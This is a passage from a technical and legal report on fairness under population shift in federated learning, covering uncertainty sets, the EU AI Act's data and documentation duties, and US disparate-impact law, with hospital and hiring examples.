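| Limit on the movement of the risk difference | A limit on the variance of each group's weights | Target features and group membership |
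| Limit on the risk difference under label shift | People with the same outcome keep the same features, and outcome rates change by a limited amount | Target outcomes |
| Wasserstein audit | The target is within the radius, with the same shares of groups and outcomes | Features and group membership test part of it, and outcomes the rest |
| Averages from a multicalibrated predictor | The relation is unchanged, and the class contains the target's weights | Features test the weights but not the relation |
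| Groups without labels | A minimum group size, and no change in the population | Outside statistics on the group's size |
| People outside the data | A limit on how outcomes differ there | Only outcomes from such people |

Without any data from the target population, the developer cannot fully test any of these premises and has to rely on knowledge of the setting. A larger uncertainty set makes a premise more likely to be true but usually reduces accuracy.

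Passing a test of the mixture premise is also weaker evidence than failing one. If a classifier can easily tell the new town's patients from every mixture of the hospitals' patients, the premise is false. But the premise may still be false if the classifier can't, because the difference may be too small to detect in the sample or may involve something nobody recorded.

Before relying on the model, the hospitals can collect outcomes in the new town. They would store the model's predictions for patients discharged over thirty days, without acting on them, and wait to see who comes back. With about 600 randomly chosen patients, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than 5 percentage points is at most 5%. A group that makes up a tenth of the town would supply only about 60 of those patients, so its margin would be about 16 percentage points.

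## Which population the law asks developers to consider

Agnostic training assumes that the population a model will serve is unknown, but the law usually assumes that it can be identified. The EU's AI Act requires developers to describe the people a system is intended for, and US employment law compares how a selection procedure treats the people who actually applied.

### The intended population in EU law

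Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, credit-scoring tools and the AI in some medical devices. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is intended to be used. The data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires. Providers, the organisations that put a system on the market, must check the data for gaps and for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

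The provider specifies a system's intended purpose and so in effect chooses the target population. If the hospitals' developer offers the model only to hospitals in their own region, the coastal town full of retirees is not part of that population. Offering it to every hospital in the country would include the town, and a shortage of older patients in the training data would become a gap to address.

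A provider who intends the model for any mix of city and rural patients has described something very like an uncertainty set. Article 10 doesn't specify whether the data must suit every mix or only a typical one.

The article allows several datasets to meet its requirements together. This suits federated learning, because the rural hospital's records need not be representative by themselves. But the requirements apply to data, and the article doesn't limit the worst group's loss or the risk difference. Agnostic training can't replace representative data, because it can't supply data on patients whom no client has treated.

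### When the duties apply

Article 10 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining the same model with new clients would count as a significant change.

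One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management, according to a timeline updated that month in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A draft described in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* is meant to define how to measure representativeness. Until it is finished, there is no agreed number for what counts as "sufficiently representative".

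### Disparate impact in the United States

The National Law Review explains that US law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. Both categories come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

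If a claimant shows a disparate impact, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less impact.

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting such an impact, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The guidelines generally treated a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Because the rule uses a ratio, it can disagree with the risk difference. Selection rates of 4% and 8% fail the rule with a ratio of 0.5, although their risk difference of 0.04 is within the limit of 0.05 that Du and colleagues use. Rates of 75% and 90% have an acceptable ratio of 0.83, but their risk difference of 0.15 exceeds that limit.

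In 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for federally funded programmes, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026).

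Also in June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been interpreting Title VII unconstitutionally. In its view, unequal outcomes may be evidence of intentional discrimination but can't create liability by themselves. On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule (TrustList, *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*).

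None of this repeals Title VII, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions do not bind courts. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. Employers may be more exposed than before, because the guidelines had given a safe harbour to those that properly validated their selection tests.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that discriminates in effect, even unintentionally. But the executive order also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. Employers who operate in several states still have good reason to compare selection rates, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring them.

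### Worst-group loss and selection rates can disagree

Suppose an employer screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group 1, 60 applicants could do the job, and in group 0, 30 could. The employer wants an error rate of at most 20% in each group and has three models to choose from:

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: suitable + unsuitable people selected | 55 + 5 | 45 + 0 | 50 + 0 |
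| Group 0: suitable + unsuitable people selected | 25 + 5 | 15 + 30 | 30 + 10 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 30/60 = 0.50 | 45/45 = 1.00 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Error rate, group 1 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Error rate, group 0 | 10% | 45% | 10% |

Model X meets the target for the worst-off group but fails the four-fifths rule. Model Y passes the rule with a ratio of 1 but misclassifies 45% of group 0, rejecting half of the suitable applicants and selecting 30 unsuitable ones.

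Failing the four-fifths rule wouldn't make model X unlawful. The employer could argue that it identifies suitable people well, which is a strong defence if the measure of suitability is sound. A claimant could then point to model Z, which selects the same number of people with the same error rates and narrowly passes the rule. Minimax fairness would not have led the employer to choose Z, since the highest error rate is 10% for both.

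Model Z has a legal weakness too. It misses ten suitable people in group 1 and none in group 0, so rejected applicants from group 1 could complain of unfair treatment. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, which probably rules out the simplest way of turning X into Z.

Selection rates also depend on who applies. For the follow-up model that favours older patients, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates was 1 in the training data but is 0.6 in the town where only group 1 is older. Title VII applies to each employer separately, so if several employers train a hiring model together, equal rates in their pooled data would not protect an employer whose own applicants are selected at different rates across groups.

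### Who chooses the groups and the uncertainty set

In the EU, much of the choice lies with the companies involved. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on managing bias, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. (A deployer is an organisation that uses it.)

At a minimum, however, Article 10 requires providers to look for any bias likely to affect health and safety. They would have to examine whether the hospitals' model serves rural patients badly, even though living in the countryside is not usually a protected characteristic. Outside health and safety, such groups have less protection. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for Europe's equality bodies, lists unclear thresholds and discrimination against new, unprotected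 groups as open challenges.

Title VII has a fixed list of characteristics, and protecting the worst-off client does nothing in particular for the groups on that list.

Neither Article 10 nor Title VII makes anyone responsible for choosing an uncertainty set. The hospitals could ask clinicians and patients' representatives which towns might adopt the model, preferably before training, because a developer who chooses the set after seeing the results can leave out the populations on which the model fails.

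### May clients record and use group membership?

A developer needs to know people's ethnicity to check whether a model treats ethnic groups equally, but EU data-protection law generally forbids processing such data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) studies the AI Act's original exception to this ban, Article 10(5). The Digital Omnibus replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a.

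Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends the same permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to look for bias. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, so developers can prepare before Article 10 applies. Sex and age aren't among the sensitive categories, so a hospital can compare men with women under the ordinary data-protection rules.

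The conditions are strict, and several matter for federated learning:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. A developer might have to explain why a method that needs no group labels would not do.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data. Federated learning keeps the raw labels with the client, but a network would probably need secure aggregation to stop sums over very small groups from revealing them. Sending out real records as kernel centres would be hard to defend.
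- The developer must delete the data once the bias has been corrected, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first. If the population changes later, the hospitals may have to collect group membership again to measure the gap.

A hospital that contributes records but never uses the model may be neither a provider nor a deployer, so Article 4a might not cover it. A network would need to settle this before its members start recording ethnicity for the purpose.

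In the US, the greater difficulty is how an employer uses the data. On the day it voted on the guidelines, the EEOC also voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The vote doesn't forbid employers to keep such records.

Using race to train a model is riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not discard promotion test results because of their racial pattern unless it had strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact. A parity constraint or a weight for each racial group uses race during training, even if the finished model doesn't take race as an input. An employer that uses either one to avoid a disparate impact claim could therefore face a disparate treatment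 claim. Client weights and CVaR methods avoid the disparate treatment problem because they don't use race, but they don't ensure similar selection rates.

### A named population or a wider set

When the law names a population, developers and regulators know in advance what to test. Under the European Commission's *Article 42* page, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its intended setting is presumed to meet Article 10's requirement about that setting, but not its separate requirement that the data be representative. An uncertainty set has no natural boundary, so two regulators could disagree about whether a developer should have included a particular coastal town. Developers could not meet a legal duty to guarantee good results for people unlike anyone in the data. Preparing a model for unlikely populations also makes it worse for the people it does serve.

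A provider can describe the intended population narrowly to be certain which population the law asks it to consider, while expecting customers elsewhere to use the system anyway. Even an honest description goes out of date as patients and treatments change.

These arguments conflict less if the law treats training and testing separately. Developers can test a finished model on a wide set of populations without the loss of accuracy that comes from training for them. A regulator could let developers train for the named population and require them to report how the model performs on a wider set, without requiring it to meet a standard on that set.

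### What a developer could document

The AI Act already requires providers to document some of this. The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page applies to high-risk systems from the same dates as Article 10. It doesn't mention uncertainty sets, but the research in earlier sections suggests natural additions:

| Required by Annex IV | Useful addition |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about the people on whom the system is intended to be used | The set of target populations, who chose it and why |
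| What the system is designed to optimise, and trade-offs made to comply with the Act | The accuracy given up on the most likely population |
| Accuracy overall and for specific groups, and measures of potentially discriminatory impacts | The highest loss and risk difference found in the set, and where they occur |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination | Results outside the set, and kinds of people missing from the data |
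| A plan for monitoring the system after release | The changes in population that would trigger a new test |

For the one-parameter example, suppose the hospitals expect a rural share between 5% and 30% and train against the worst mixture in that range. The record could compare the resulting model with the pooled one:

| Average loss | Pooled model (w = 3) | Robust model (w = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training (10% rural) | 5.5 | 7.5 |
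| Worst mix in the set (30% rural) | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| Entirely rural, outside the set | 50.5 | 34.5 |

The robust model is better only where more than 20% of patients are rural, so a hospital that knows its rural share can tell which of the two would suit it better. An entirely rural hospital could see from the last row that it should use neither, since a model trained for its patients could reach a loss of 10.
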